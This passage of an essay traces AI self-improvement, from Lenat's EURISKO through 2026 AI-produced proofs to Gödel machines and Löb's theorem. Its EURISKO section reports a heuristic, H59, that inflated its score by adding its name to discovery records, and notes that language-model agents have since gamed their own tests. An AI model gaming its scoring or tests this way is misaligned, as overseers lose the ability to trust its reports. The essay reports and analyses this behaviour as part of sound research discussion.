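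The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 large ships. After four exchanges of fire, it would have one ship left and EURISKO would have 46. The fleet won the national tournament in San Mateo, California, in July 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if the program entered and won in 1983, so he withdrew.

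The second win is better evidence of learning than the first. The rule changes had made the old fleet useless, but most of EURISKO's general heuristics about the game still held. The organisers of a regional tournament in February 1982 announced a dozen changes only a couple of days in advance, and the program still produced a winning fleet in time.

Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut the crew's size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real navies.

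He also intervened after every 12 hours or so of running, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He attributed about 60 per cent of the victory to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. This split is his personal estimate, and there was no run without his edits to compare it with.

Lenat's accounts also differ about one of the cleverest parts of the fleet, a tiny ship that enemies could rarely hit. In the 1983 paper, a lifeboat survives a simulated battle and its design becomes one of the program's strategies. The article on microcircuits, published a year earlier, says that EURISKO did not fully recognize the lifeboat's significance and that Lenat noticed it one morning. Human players could also come up with the general approach, since a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981.

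### Searching for new circuits

In July 1981, Lenat began using EURISKO to design three-dimensional microchips with William Sutherland, who knew both AI and electronics, and James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who could make the chips. They represented a circuit as a small block of tiles, each made of a material such as metal or treated silicon, and had EURISKO simulate what the block would do.

When EURISKO combined tiles without guidance, it produced a design every 0.9 seconds, and about one in 10,000 was valuable. When guided by about a hundred heuristics, it took 30 seconds per design, but one in ten was valuable. The average wait for a valuable design fell from two and a half hours to five minutes. The same article elsewhere puts the unguided rate below one in a billion, which would make the wait more than 28 years, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

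Most of the results came from a heuristic for making things more symmetrical. It took an ordinary transistor gate, which has a piece of metal above a channel, and added another piece below. The new device computed logical OR. Six of the first twelve designs from this heuristic were valuable, although Gibbons had already invented one of them. The twelfth computed two logical functions at once, and Gibbons made it in his laboratory in April 1982.

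The result is strong evidence that good heuristics help a search, but weaker evidence that EURISKO could invent them, because its general heuristics came from earlier subjects, where people had supplied many of the originals. The project did produce a few new design rules, such as running the wires in alternate metal layers at right angles.

One of EURISKO's changes to itself also caused trouble by introducing a bug into its code. The bug made the program treat the right-hand edge of a circuit design as joined to the left-hand edge, upside down, as on a Möbius strip (a band with a half twist). EURISKO then reported a very compact memory circuit that would work if built on such a strip. The circuit looked wrong to the researchers, who then found the bug.

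### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it but could not see what made it so useful. He eventually found that whenever the program made a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO raised a heuristic's score when the heuristic produced valuable things, and it used each unit's record to identify what had produced that unit. But any heuristic could write to that record. Changing a name there took far less work than making a discovery, and the scoring system could not distinguish the two. A rule that raised its own score would survive without any intent to cheat, because EURISKO generated many new rules and kept those with high scores.

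This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not change it.

That solution would prevent a seed AI from improving the code that judges its changes, but if the code is left open, the program can corrupt it. Protecting the code also would not help if the score measures the wrong thing. In Traveller, the program exploited gaps in the rules just as H59 exploited a gap in the scoring. Lenat was pleased because he wanted to win the tournament, which used the same rules as his simulator. If he had wanted good warships, the simulator's results would have misled him even though the program had not tampered with it. Agents built on language models have since gamed their own tests in similar ways.

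Lenat caught H59 because its high score excited him and he wanted to know how it worked. His intervention was less necessary when EURISKO produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, because that heuristic was one of the first to be deleted.

### Why progress slowed

Lenat's explanation begins with AM, which defined each concept with a short piece of code in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. The code for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its elements were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for lists of lists, which is a sensible idea. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring small LISP programs, and had succeeded because so many of them describe useful mathematics. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small edits stopped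 producing anything meaningful.

At first, each heuristic had one If slot and one Then slot, often containing more than a page of code. When Lenat let heuristics modify each other, the results were terrible "time after time". Over six years, he and his program broke these slots into dozens of more specific ones. For example, many rules ended by printing something, so Lenat created a slot just for final printing. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics.

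Lenat and Brown (1984) made this central to their diagnosis in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They argued that changing the form of a concept is useful only if the representation ties form closely to content, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in what such programs discover. If they were right, the share of small changes that help depends partly on the language in which a program is written, and the people who chose AM's language had done some of its discovering in advance.

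EURISKO could also use the specific slots to identify what each piece of code was for. Lenat observed that this knowledge allowed meaningful changes "almost all the time, rather than almost never". This supports the claim in Yudkowsky's order of abilities that knowing a part's purpose helps a program improve it. However, EURISKO's understanding was limited, and much of it came from the people who had defined the slots.

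EURISKO had no such help when it changed its own code. LISP has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO correctly worked out that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began substituting one for the other in its own program. This occasionally improved the program, but most replacements of EQUAL with EQ were "downright bugs", and most replacements of EQ with EQUAL were useless.

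A fixed set of slots would not have been enough either, since each new subject needs its own vocabulary. In a passage from the 1983 conference version of their paper, reproduced in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown say that devising a suitable representation is as serious a bottleneck as communication between person and machine. EURISKO could create new slots, but did so only rarely. When its circuits came to have hundreds of parts, for example, it split the slot for parts into separate ones for gates, wires and so on.

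After about 500 hours of work in mathematics, EURISKO had considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already exhausted the subject, or that he had organised the program's knowledge too rigidly. Either way, its improvements did not make further improvements come noticeably faster.

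### How far to trust the results

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) published a critique of AM in the same journal issue as Lenat and Brown's paper, just before it. They argued that AI research relied on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was often unclear, and used AM as an example. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance, and argued that other researchers could not build on work of this kind.

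Lenat agreed with the general complaint, though he wished his critics had chosen someone else's program. He also conceded many of the details, including that the 243 rules he had published corresponded to about 150 in the running code, some of them very large. Another was that a basic source of AM's power was its ability to write and test tiny LISP programs. A reader of the published rules would have credited AM's success to mathematical judgment, when much of it came from programming techniques in the background.

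Three years later, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to find out why it worked. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that the generation of automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Haase reimplemented some of Lenat's work at MIT while developing a discovery program called Cyrano, and came to see creating new vocabularies as essential to discovery. Haase's work agrees with Lenat's diagnosis but does not reproduce the Traveller or circuit results.

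Lenat never released EURISKO's source code and later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer found AM and EURISKO among his old files in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame (2023) describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* and adds that another user has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes". Researchers can now check how its main loop works, which had puzzled readers of the papers. Testing the famous results will be harder, because Lenat did much of the later work on machines at Xerox and that version has probably not survived. A fair test would also have to leave out his daily corrections.

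### Knowledge or design?

Lenat decided that programs like EURISKO failed to scale up because they lacked a large base of knowledge about the real world. In 1984, he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts and rules into a computer by hand. According to White_Flame, he originally meant Cyc to supply knowledge to EURISKO.

EURISKO's failures offer some support for this. Lenat blamed the bugs in its main loop on the program's poor understanding of programming and of how learning works, which more knowledge might have fixed. The Traveller victories are evidence against it. Lenat credited them partly to the program's lack of common sense, since human players designed fleets that would have been reasonable in a real war and so overlooked the loopholes.

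In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson put Lenat's lesson to Yudkowsky, that AI had found most of its big insights and now needed many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong." He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big insight, that heuristics can improve heuristics, and then failed with many small ones. He said that Cyc had missed all its major goals and that a network of linked labels could not hold common sense. He thought AI designs mainly lacked the ability to form new symbols, and that once a program had this ability, the bottleneck would be designing its own architecture.

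EURISKO's history fits that account quite well. People had to set up each new subject before the program could explore it, and it never managed to redesign its own main loop. But these facts also fit Lenat's account, because a program that knows very little about programming would fail at both. To tell which account was right, someone would have had to give EURISKO extensive knowledge about programs and see whether it began to build new subjects and better versions of itself. Even if Cyc failed as completely as Yudkowsky said, its failure could not settle the question, because Lenat might simply have stored the knowledge in the wrong form. His own diagnosis of AM and EURISKO had already given him reason to worry about that.

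## Whether invention needs understanding

EURISKO contained very little knowledge of programming, yet it produced some useful rules because it could try them out and keep the ones that worked. Natural selection has done the same on a far larger scale, and it produced eyes long before it produced brains that could understand what eyes are for. How much these examples weaken Yudkowsky's order of abilities depends on whether the order is meant to be logically necessary, a description of how development will go, or the most efficient route.

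### Eyes without understanding

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky called evolution "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero". Mutations alter single letters of DNA, so they can change a larger feature, such as the curve of a lens, only by altering letters that happen to affect it. Selection tests the whole organism, and a useful mutation disappears if its carrier dies of something unrelated. Selection also tests only in the environments that ancestors met, without reasoning about which conditions may change later.

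This makes evolution slow. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky estimates that evolution takes hundreds of generations to have any effect and millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

The other drawback is that evolution can hardly ever make two changes that help together but do harm separately. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code. DNA encodes proteins using 64 three-letter words, which stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare word to a new amino acid would allow new kinds of protein, but that word already occurs all over the genome, and every occurrence would have to change to a synonym at the same moment. He allowed two exceptions. Each change might help as it arrives, or one genetic change might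 have several effects at once. The example is slightly too strong, because a few of the words have different meanings in the mitochondria of our own cells, though the mitochondrial genome is tiny, so there were few occurrences to change.

Yudkowsky also considered an eye that needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each present in 20 per cent of a population. The chance that one animal has all five is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125. He used this to explain why all members of a species share their complicated organs, but it also shows how weakly selection favours a part that is useless alone. An animal with the lens gene benefits only if it has the other four, and the chance of that is 1 in 625. If the other four are already universal, every carrier benefits. Evolution therefore adds one part at a time to parts that the whole species has, and each new part must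 be useful when it arrives. Eyes could evolve this way, from a light-sensitive patch to a cup that reveals the direction of the light, and then to a lens.

Faster testing does little to solve this problem. Suppose a particular mutation arises once in 100 million births. Two such mutations will arise in the same birth about once in 10^16 births, which is nearly 100,000 times the number of people who have ever lived. If a program tests one variant per second, each round is about 600 million times shorter than a 20-year generation. But each extra change that must arise at the same time multiplies the wait by 100 million, so the added speed makes up for only about one more change. A designer who knows why the changes belong together can make them all in a single edit.

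So evolution counts only against the logical claim. It is little evidence about development, since a population of genes is not a mind that learns. It strengthens the claim about efficiency, because the extra work a blind search needs grows exponentially with the number of parts that must change together. Yudkowsky was willing to use directed evolution on small, separate parts of a seed AI with clear measures of performance. Beyond that, he asked why anyone who had an AI available would choose an unintelligent method.

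### Models that wrote better than they read

Language models are a harder case for him than evolution, because they are fast. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and can then write new text. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposed that such models learn to produce expert-looking work without first acquiring the understanding that people nearly always need. Under this hypothesis, a person who scores the same as a model at producing something will score much higher at understanding it.

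"The Generative AI Paradox" measured understanding in two ways. In the *selective* test, the model picked the right answer from several candidates, and in the *interrogative* test it answered questions about something it had just written. The language experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets, which covered dialogue, reading, summarising, common sense and inference. At least one model beat people at producing answers but lost to them at choosing answers on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7.

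The gap widened when the wrong answers were subtle. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were nearly right. People were accurate in both cases. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, but when questioned about it, answered that they had sketched only one.

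Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The human judges often preferred GPT-4's answers because they were longer and more elegant, so the production scores may partly reflect polish. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. The image models were less accurate at producing pictures than at choosing them, so the paradox there also depends on assuming that ordinary people would draw worse. Still, the fall from 100 to 19 per cent is hard to explain if writing a good summary requires knowing what would make it wrong. In 2023, at least, models could produce useful text with a much poorer understanding of it than a person would have needed to write it.

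Those models have since been replaced, and the most telling evidence about their successors comes from mathematics, where one undetected mistake can ruin a whole proof. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler. If a proof has 300 steps and each is right 99 per cent of the time, the whole proof is right only about 5 per cent of the time. To reach 97 per cent for the whole proof, each step must be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

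*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof of a major result about the distribution of prime numbers, which an OpenAI model had produced by October. The proof also passed a computer check, so the process that wrote it must have avoided or caught nearly all of its own errors. This shows that the earlier weakness at spotting subtle mistakes was not a fixed property of systems that learn by predicting text. Writing a proof is a different test from choosing between summaries, however, so the result does not show that today's models would beat people on the 2023 datasets.

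### What one model learned about programs

A model's answers are indirect evidence of what goes on inside it. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked inside a model directly. They trained a fairly small model on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. Their version had five instructions and no loops or branches. Before each program, the training text included five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them. It never included the grids from partway through a program's run, and the model only had to predict the next symbol.

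The researchers then gave the model new pairs of grids and had it write a program to match each pair. Its success rate stayed at about 10 per cent for the first half of training, and at one point it answered every request with nine instructions to pick up a marker. Over the next quarter, its programs became more varied and the rate rose to 25 per cent. In the last quarter, the rate rose above 90 per cent.

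Jin and Rinard tested whether the model was keeping track of the robot by training *probes*, small separate programs, to predict the robot's position, direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's internal activity. By the end of training, the best probe scored 82.3 per cent. Over the second half of training, the probes' scores and the model's success rate rose together, and each accounted for more than four-fifths of the variation in the other.

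But the probe, rather than the model, might be tracking the robot. If the model's activity contained only a list of the instructions so far, a powerful enough probe could learn to follow them. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions meant so that, for example, "turn right" meant "move". They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to read that from the same activity. If the activity had contained only a list, the new probes would have done just as well, but the simplest probe's score fell from 63.2 to 53.1 per cent and the most powerful one's from 82.3 to 76.1. The model was therefore representing what the programs did as well as how they were written.

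Jin and Rinard describe the representation and the success rate as developing "in lockstep". They examined the model only about once in every 5 per cent of training, so they could have missed a short lead by either one. The middle phase suggests that there was no strict order, because the probes did worst then, while the success rate was already rising from 10 to 25 per cent. The model wrote some correct programs when its tracking was poorest, but most of the later gain came as the tracking improved.

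The experiment also does not show whether the model used the representation to write its programs. In a study of the board game Othello that Jin and Rinard cite, researchers did test for such use. They edited a model's internal record of the board and found that its next moves fitted the edited position. Jin and Rinard's evidence that the Karel model planned ahead is weak. Their best probe predicted the robot's state one instruction ahead with 79.2 per cent accuracy, but someone who knew the current state and assumed it would not change would have been right 83.9 per cent of the time. Two instructions ahead, the probe was slightly more accurate than that assumption, at 77.3 per cent against 75.6.

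In Yudkowsky's terms, the probes found representing and some noticing, but they did not test whether the model knew what any instruction was for. The result still matters for the claim about development, because he expected programmers to design an AI's sense for code, and nobody designed one for this model. Training rewarded correct prediction, and the model formed a representation of the robot in the process. If larger models learn like this one, the early abilities develop alongside invention, and a builder does not have to finish one ability before starting the next.

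### When checking is easier than finding

A model can invent with less understanding if something else judges its work. How much less depends on how hard the work is to judge.

An invention is sometimes very easy to check. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another map of the same kind will undo it. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Mathematicians had failed to find such a map for 87 years, but checking it takes routine algebra. One calculates the stretching factor, then shows that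 the map cannot be undone, for example by finding two points that it sends to the same place.

Checking is much harder when the claim covers every case. Suppose an AI writes a new sorting routine. A list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible starting orders, and at a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 77,000 years. A tester who samples a few thousand will catch crude mistakes but may miss a rare one. Subtle errors also make checking harder, as GPT-4's choices between summaries showed. Sometimes the available test measures the wrong thing, as when H59 was credited with EURISKO's discoveries.

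With a formal proof, a machine can check line by line that a claim holds in every case. The mathematician or AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on understanding the theorem or knowing how anyone thought of the proof, and it works on proofs too long for any person to read. Anthropic reports that in 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a formal version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, in a little under two weeks.

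Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the theorem they want proved. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. The formal statement of the 199-page result about primes is nine lines long, so a mathematician can read it in a few minutes and leave the rest of the checking to the machine.

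The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reported a bug that let Lean accept a bogus, screenshot-sized proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. People found and reported this bug, but a program searching for anything Lean would accept might find a similar one before it found a real proof, much as EURISKO's search turned up H59.

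Even a perfect checker can only evaluate candidates. Something has to propose them, and if good ones are rare enough, the search will never find one. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which pairs language models with automatic scoring, depend on the model to propose good candidates often enough for the search to succeed.

### The mathematics of 2026

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The Russian news report *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov 2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. A rule can move the points of such a space while respecting addition and scaling and never stretching anything beyond a fixed limit. The problem is whether every such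 rule keeps some smaller flat slice, other than the single point at zero, within itself. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built rules with no such slice in more general spaces, where angles need not make sense. Claude built one in a Hilbert space, so the answer is no.

The auditing website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof from its source files in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The proof passed three separately written checkers on a version of Lean released after the bug fix. The auditors also compared the formal statement with the real problem and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. As a further test, they deleted the requirement that the slice be *closed*, meaning that it contains all its limit points. The theorem is false without this requirement, and the altered proof failed as expected.

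AI systems now invent by any ordinary standard, and this example is one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

Finding odd examples that are hard to stumble on and easy to check might take little understanding, but such examples were a minority of the results in OpenAI's release of October 2026. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among its 372 problems, or 21 per cent. Most of the others were general proofs, which a lucky guess is very unlikely to produce.

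The model also used too little computing for blind search. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to it, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. Leech and colleagues translate this, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model writes. If one attempt at a proof takes 20,000 tokens, 20 million tokens allow only 1,000 attempts. A random search would not find a working sixty-symbol program in 1,000 attempts, let alone a sixty-page proof. So the model's proposals must have been astronomically better than random ones. Yudkowsky expected this reduction in search to come from noticing features and knowing what parts are for.

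A large memory for other people's methods could provide some of the same saving. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on the website Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a smooth geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The model had obviously learned it from published work, but Sauer calls the two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". Using the trick in both took more than recall, because the model had to recognise a similarity between them that was not obvious.

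One of the solutions looks even more like reasoning from a purpose. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no method can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They wanted to know whether the same holds for fractions. The question stayed open because the standard plan required a way to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, and nobody could find a suitable one. Picking them out was only a way to settle the question, and the model's 62-page proof does without it. A program that knew the plan but not the purpose of each step would have kept looking for the missing step.

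This is an inference from finished work, which may make the process look better than it was. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, nobody outside the company can see how many approaches failed first, or whether the model had a reason to drop the standard step or just tried something else.

### What "understanding" could still mean

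Yudkowsky's claim that invention needs understanding can be tested only if "understanding" is defined so that some evidence could count against the claim. If the word means whatever enables a system to invent, the claim is true by definition, and any results would be consistent with it, including these. If it means being able to explain a design and answer questions about it, evolution shows that invention doesn't require it, and GPT-4 showed that fluent writing requires surprisingly little of it.

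Mathematicians have a promising account of understanding, based on what it lets a person do next. Fortune quotes a description of understanding a result as making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's problems, they could do all sorts of new things with them.

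This suggests that a program that designs things understands a part to the extent that it can tell, before testing, which changes will help, even when the part's purpose or surroundings change. Suppose the program has replaced a slow search through a sorted list of accounts with binary search, and someone then tells it that new accounts will arrive out of order. If it understood its improvement, it should know at once that binary search is no longer safe, whereas if it had merely kept the version that scored best, it would find out only when the search returned wrong answers.

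Evolution scores close to zero on this test, since after billions of years its mutations are hardly more likely to be useful. It still invents, so the test does not make the premise true by definition. The premise becomes a prediction that, with the same number of trials, a system that scores higher will invent more, and that its lead will grow with the number of changes that have to be made together. That prediction could fail where trials are quick and small changes are enough to bring improvement.

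It also changes where the order matters. A system can find its first improvement by luck and work out afterwards why it was good. Similarly, the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction for people after the proof had passed the checkers. That understanding came too late to help with the construction itself, but it could help with later inventions. If a program builds on its own results, Yudkowsky may only need it to understand each invention before it makes the next.

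A seed AI would need this kind of understanding more than a mathematician does, because it would have less outside help. Nobody can formalize the claim "this version is more intelligent" in nine lines of Lean. If the AI rewrites the part of itself that forms concepts, the change may affect any task it does, and a test can sample only a few of those tasks.

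## Proving that a self-modification is an improvement

A proof can cover tasks that a test leaves out. The strictest way to make understanding come before invention would be to let a program change itself only after it has proved that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a program in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to write formal statements that refer to themselves.

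### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. The *solver* does the machine's ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and can be any existing learning program. The *proof searcher* looks for rewrites of the machine's code and for proofs that they are worth making. A rewrite may replace any of this code, including the proof searcher.

1. The builders write axioms describing the hardware, the machine's starting code, the cost of each computation and whatever they know about the environment. The hardware axioms specify how each step changes the contents of memory.
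2. They define the machine's *utility*, typically the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life.
3. The proof searcher runs small programs called *proof techniques*. Each one writes a candidate rewrite and builds up a list of theorems. It can add to the list only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems or recording what is now in memory, so it cannot slip in an unsupported step.
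4. A checking instruction examines the latest theorem. It is looking for one particular kind, which states that switching to the rewrite at a given moment will bring higher utility than leaving the present code to carry on searching.
5. If it finds one, and the moment has not passed, it flips a switch and hands control to the rewrite. Nothing else can flip the switch.

In the first step, the axioms can describe the code completely even though they are part of it, because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

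### The sense in which it is optimal

Suppose the machine can expect 100 units of reward from its present code, and finds a rewrite A that would bring 110 but delete the proof searcher. If left in place, the searcher would find a rewrite B worth 125, after subtracting the reward lost to the extra search. A greedy machine would still adopt A at once. But leaving the code alone for now is worth 125, so the theorem required to adopt A is false, and this machine keeps searching.

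Under Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, any rewrite a Gödel machine makes is better than waiting for whatever its search would have found later. This guarantee is relative to the utility function, axioms and proof searcher that the builders chose, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. The machine may never find a rewrite, and if its axioms about the world are false, it could prove that a disastrous rewrite is good.

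The rule also protects the machine's goals. A Gödel machine may replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better by the standards of the old one. It therefore could not switch to a bogus function that gave huge rewards for nothing.

To gain this protection, the machine has to prove something about the value of its own future search, but it doesn't have to calculate that value exactly. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, which he thinks would clearly be worth the short time it takes to install.

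### Why it has made no interesting rewrite

The initial proof searcher tries proof techniques in phases. Each technique *w* has a starting probability *P*(*w*), which is smaller for longer techniques. In phase *i*, the searcher runs every technique with a probability of at least 1/2^*i* for up to 2^*i* × *P*(*w*) steps. A technique that has a probability of 1/1,024 and needs 1,000 steps will finish in phase 20. By then, the searcher has used at most about 2.1 million steps, roughly 2,000 times what the technique needed alone.

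If each extra bit halves the probability, a technique 300 bits long (less than 40 characters of ordinary text) has a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10^90. No computer could run that search. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher has the best possible *order* of complexity, but that measure excludes any slowdown that stays constant as the problems get harder, and 1/*P*(*w*) is such a constant. He hoped the machine would avoid this slowdown by proving that a better searcher was worth installing, but it would have to find that first proof with the slow searcher.

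*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) is a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview with a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was then building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink said that his system could pause to inspect itself about 50 million times a second. He was still encoding a formal description of how the system ran, and did not know how well theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contained the prover. Two years later, Yampolskiy judged this kind of exhaustive search infeasible in practice, and no Gödel machine has made an interesting rewrite since.

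In terms of Yudkowsky's order of abilities, the machine begins with a complete representation of its own code but no ability to identify which parts matter. Language models can now supply some of that ability, since they can write long formal proofs without trying every possibility. But a builder would still have to supply axioms that describe the machine's environment and goals precisely enough for a theorem about expected utility to mean what it should, and nobody knows how to do this for a program meant to carry out research or advise people.

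Schmidhuber answers worries about unprovable improvements by saying that people could do no better where no proof exists. That is true if "better" means finding a proof, but people often adopt unproved improvements, because they can try them out.

### Löb's theorem

A second difficulty would remain even if proofs were easy to find. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Löb's theorem is that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

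We would like to accept the sentence "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" for every *P*, since it only expresses confidence that *T* makes no mistakes. Löb showed that *T* can prove this sentence only when *T* already proves *P*. The argument uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P* is true".

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* also proves that it proves *L*, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. Combining this with what *L* means, *T* proves *P*.
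2. *T* can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*".
3. Now add the assumption that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Together with step 2, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *P* is true".
4. That sentence is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
5. *T* can confirm that it has proved *L*, so by step 3 it proves *P*.

If a system could prove that any proof it gave of "0 equals 1" would be correct, it would also prove that 0 equals 1.

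Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem, based on work by Andrew Critch, for proofs within a size limit *k*, and the same conclusion holds when *k* is large enough. The theorem is useful in that setting, where it implies that if a program cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, two copies of it will both find the proof.

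### Why a program cannot trust its successor's proofs

Suppose a program A controls the water flowing into a tank. It may use a valve setting only after proving in *T* that the setting is safe. A could replace itself with B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs in *T* much faster. A cannot predict which settings B will choose, because if it could, B would be unnecessary.

A can prove from B's code that B will use a setting only if *T* proves that the setting is safe. To approve B, A must conclude that the settings B uses are in fact safe. For each setting, A therefore needs the statement "if *T* proves this setting safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove that statement only for settings it can already prove safe. If *T* proved it for every setting, *T* would also prove every setting safe, including the one that floods the building.

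A can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system than B does. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. *T*₂ adds the same kind of axioms about *T*₁ to *T*₁, and *T*₃ adds them about *T*₂ to *T*₂. A program that reasons in *T*₃ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₂, which can approve one in *T*₁, which can approve one in *T*₀. The last program cannot approve any successor that follows the same rule, so the chain stops after three rewrites.

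Each program in the chain can also prove less than its parent. *T*₁ can prove that *T*₀ is consistent, but *T*₀ cannot. If the safety of a valve setting depends on software that is reliable only if *T*₀ is consistent, the program using *T*₁ may approve the setting, but its faster successor, which uses *T*₀, must refuse it. Starting at *T*₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites but has the same drawback. Even a system that proves every numbered system consistent would not help for long, because its successor must use a particular numbered system and each later rewrite must use a lower one.

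The Gödel machine is vulnerable to this problem too, as Steunebrink acknowledged. Schmidhuber says that a proof for one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to. But if the new code will also act on proofs in the same system, the first proof may have to assume that those later proofs can be trusted. Even doubling the speed of the proof searcher is an improvement only if the rewrites it finds are good, because otherwise the machine would reach bad ones sooner.

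### Tiling agents

On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete" and says he aims to describe how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying. He illustrates goal preservation with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it. The argument covers only changes whose effects the mind foresees, so it would not stop Gandhi from taking the same pill if it were mislabeled.

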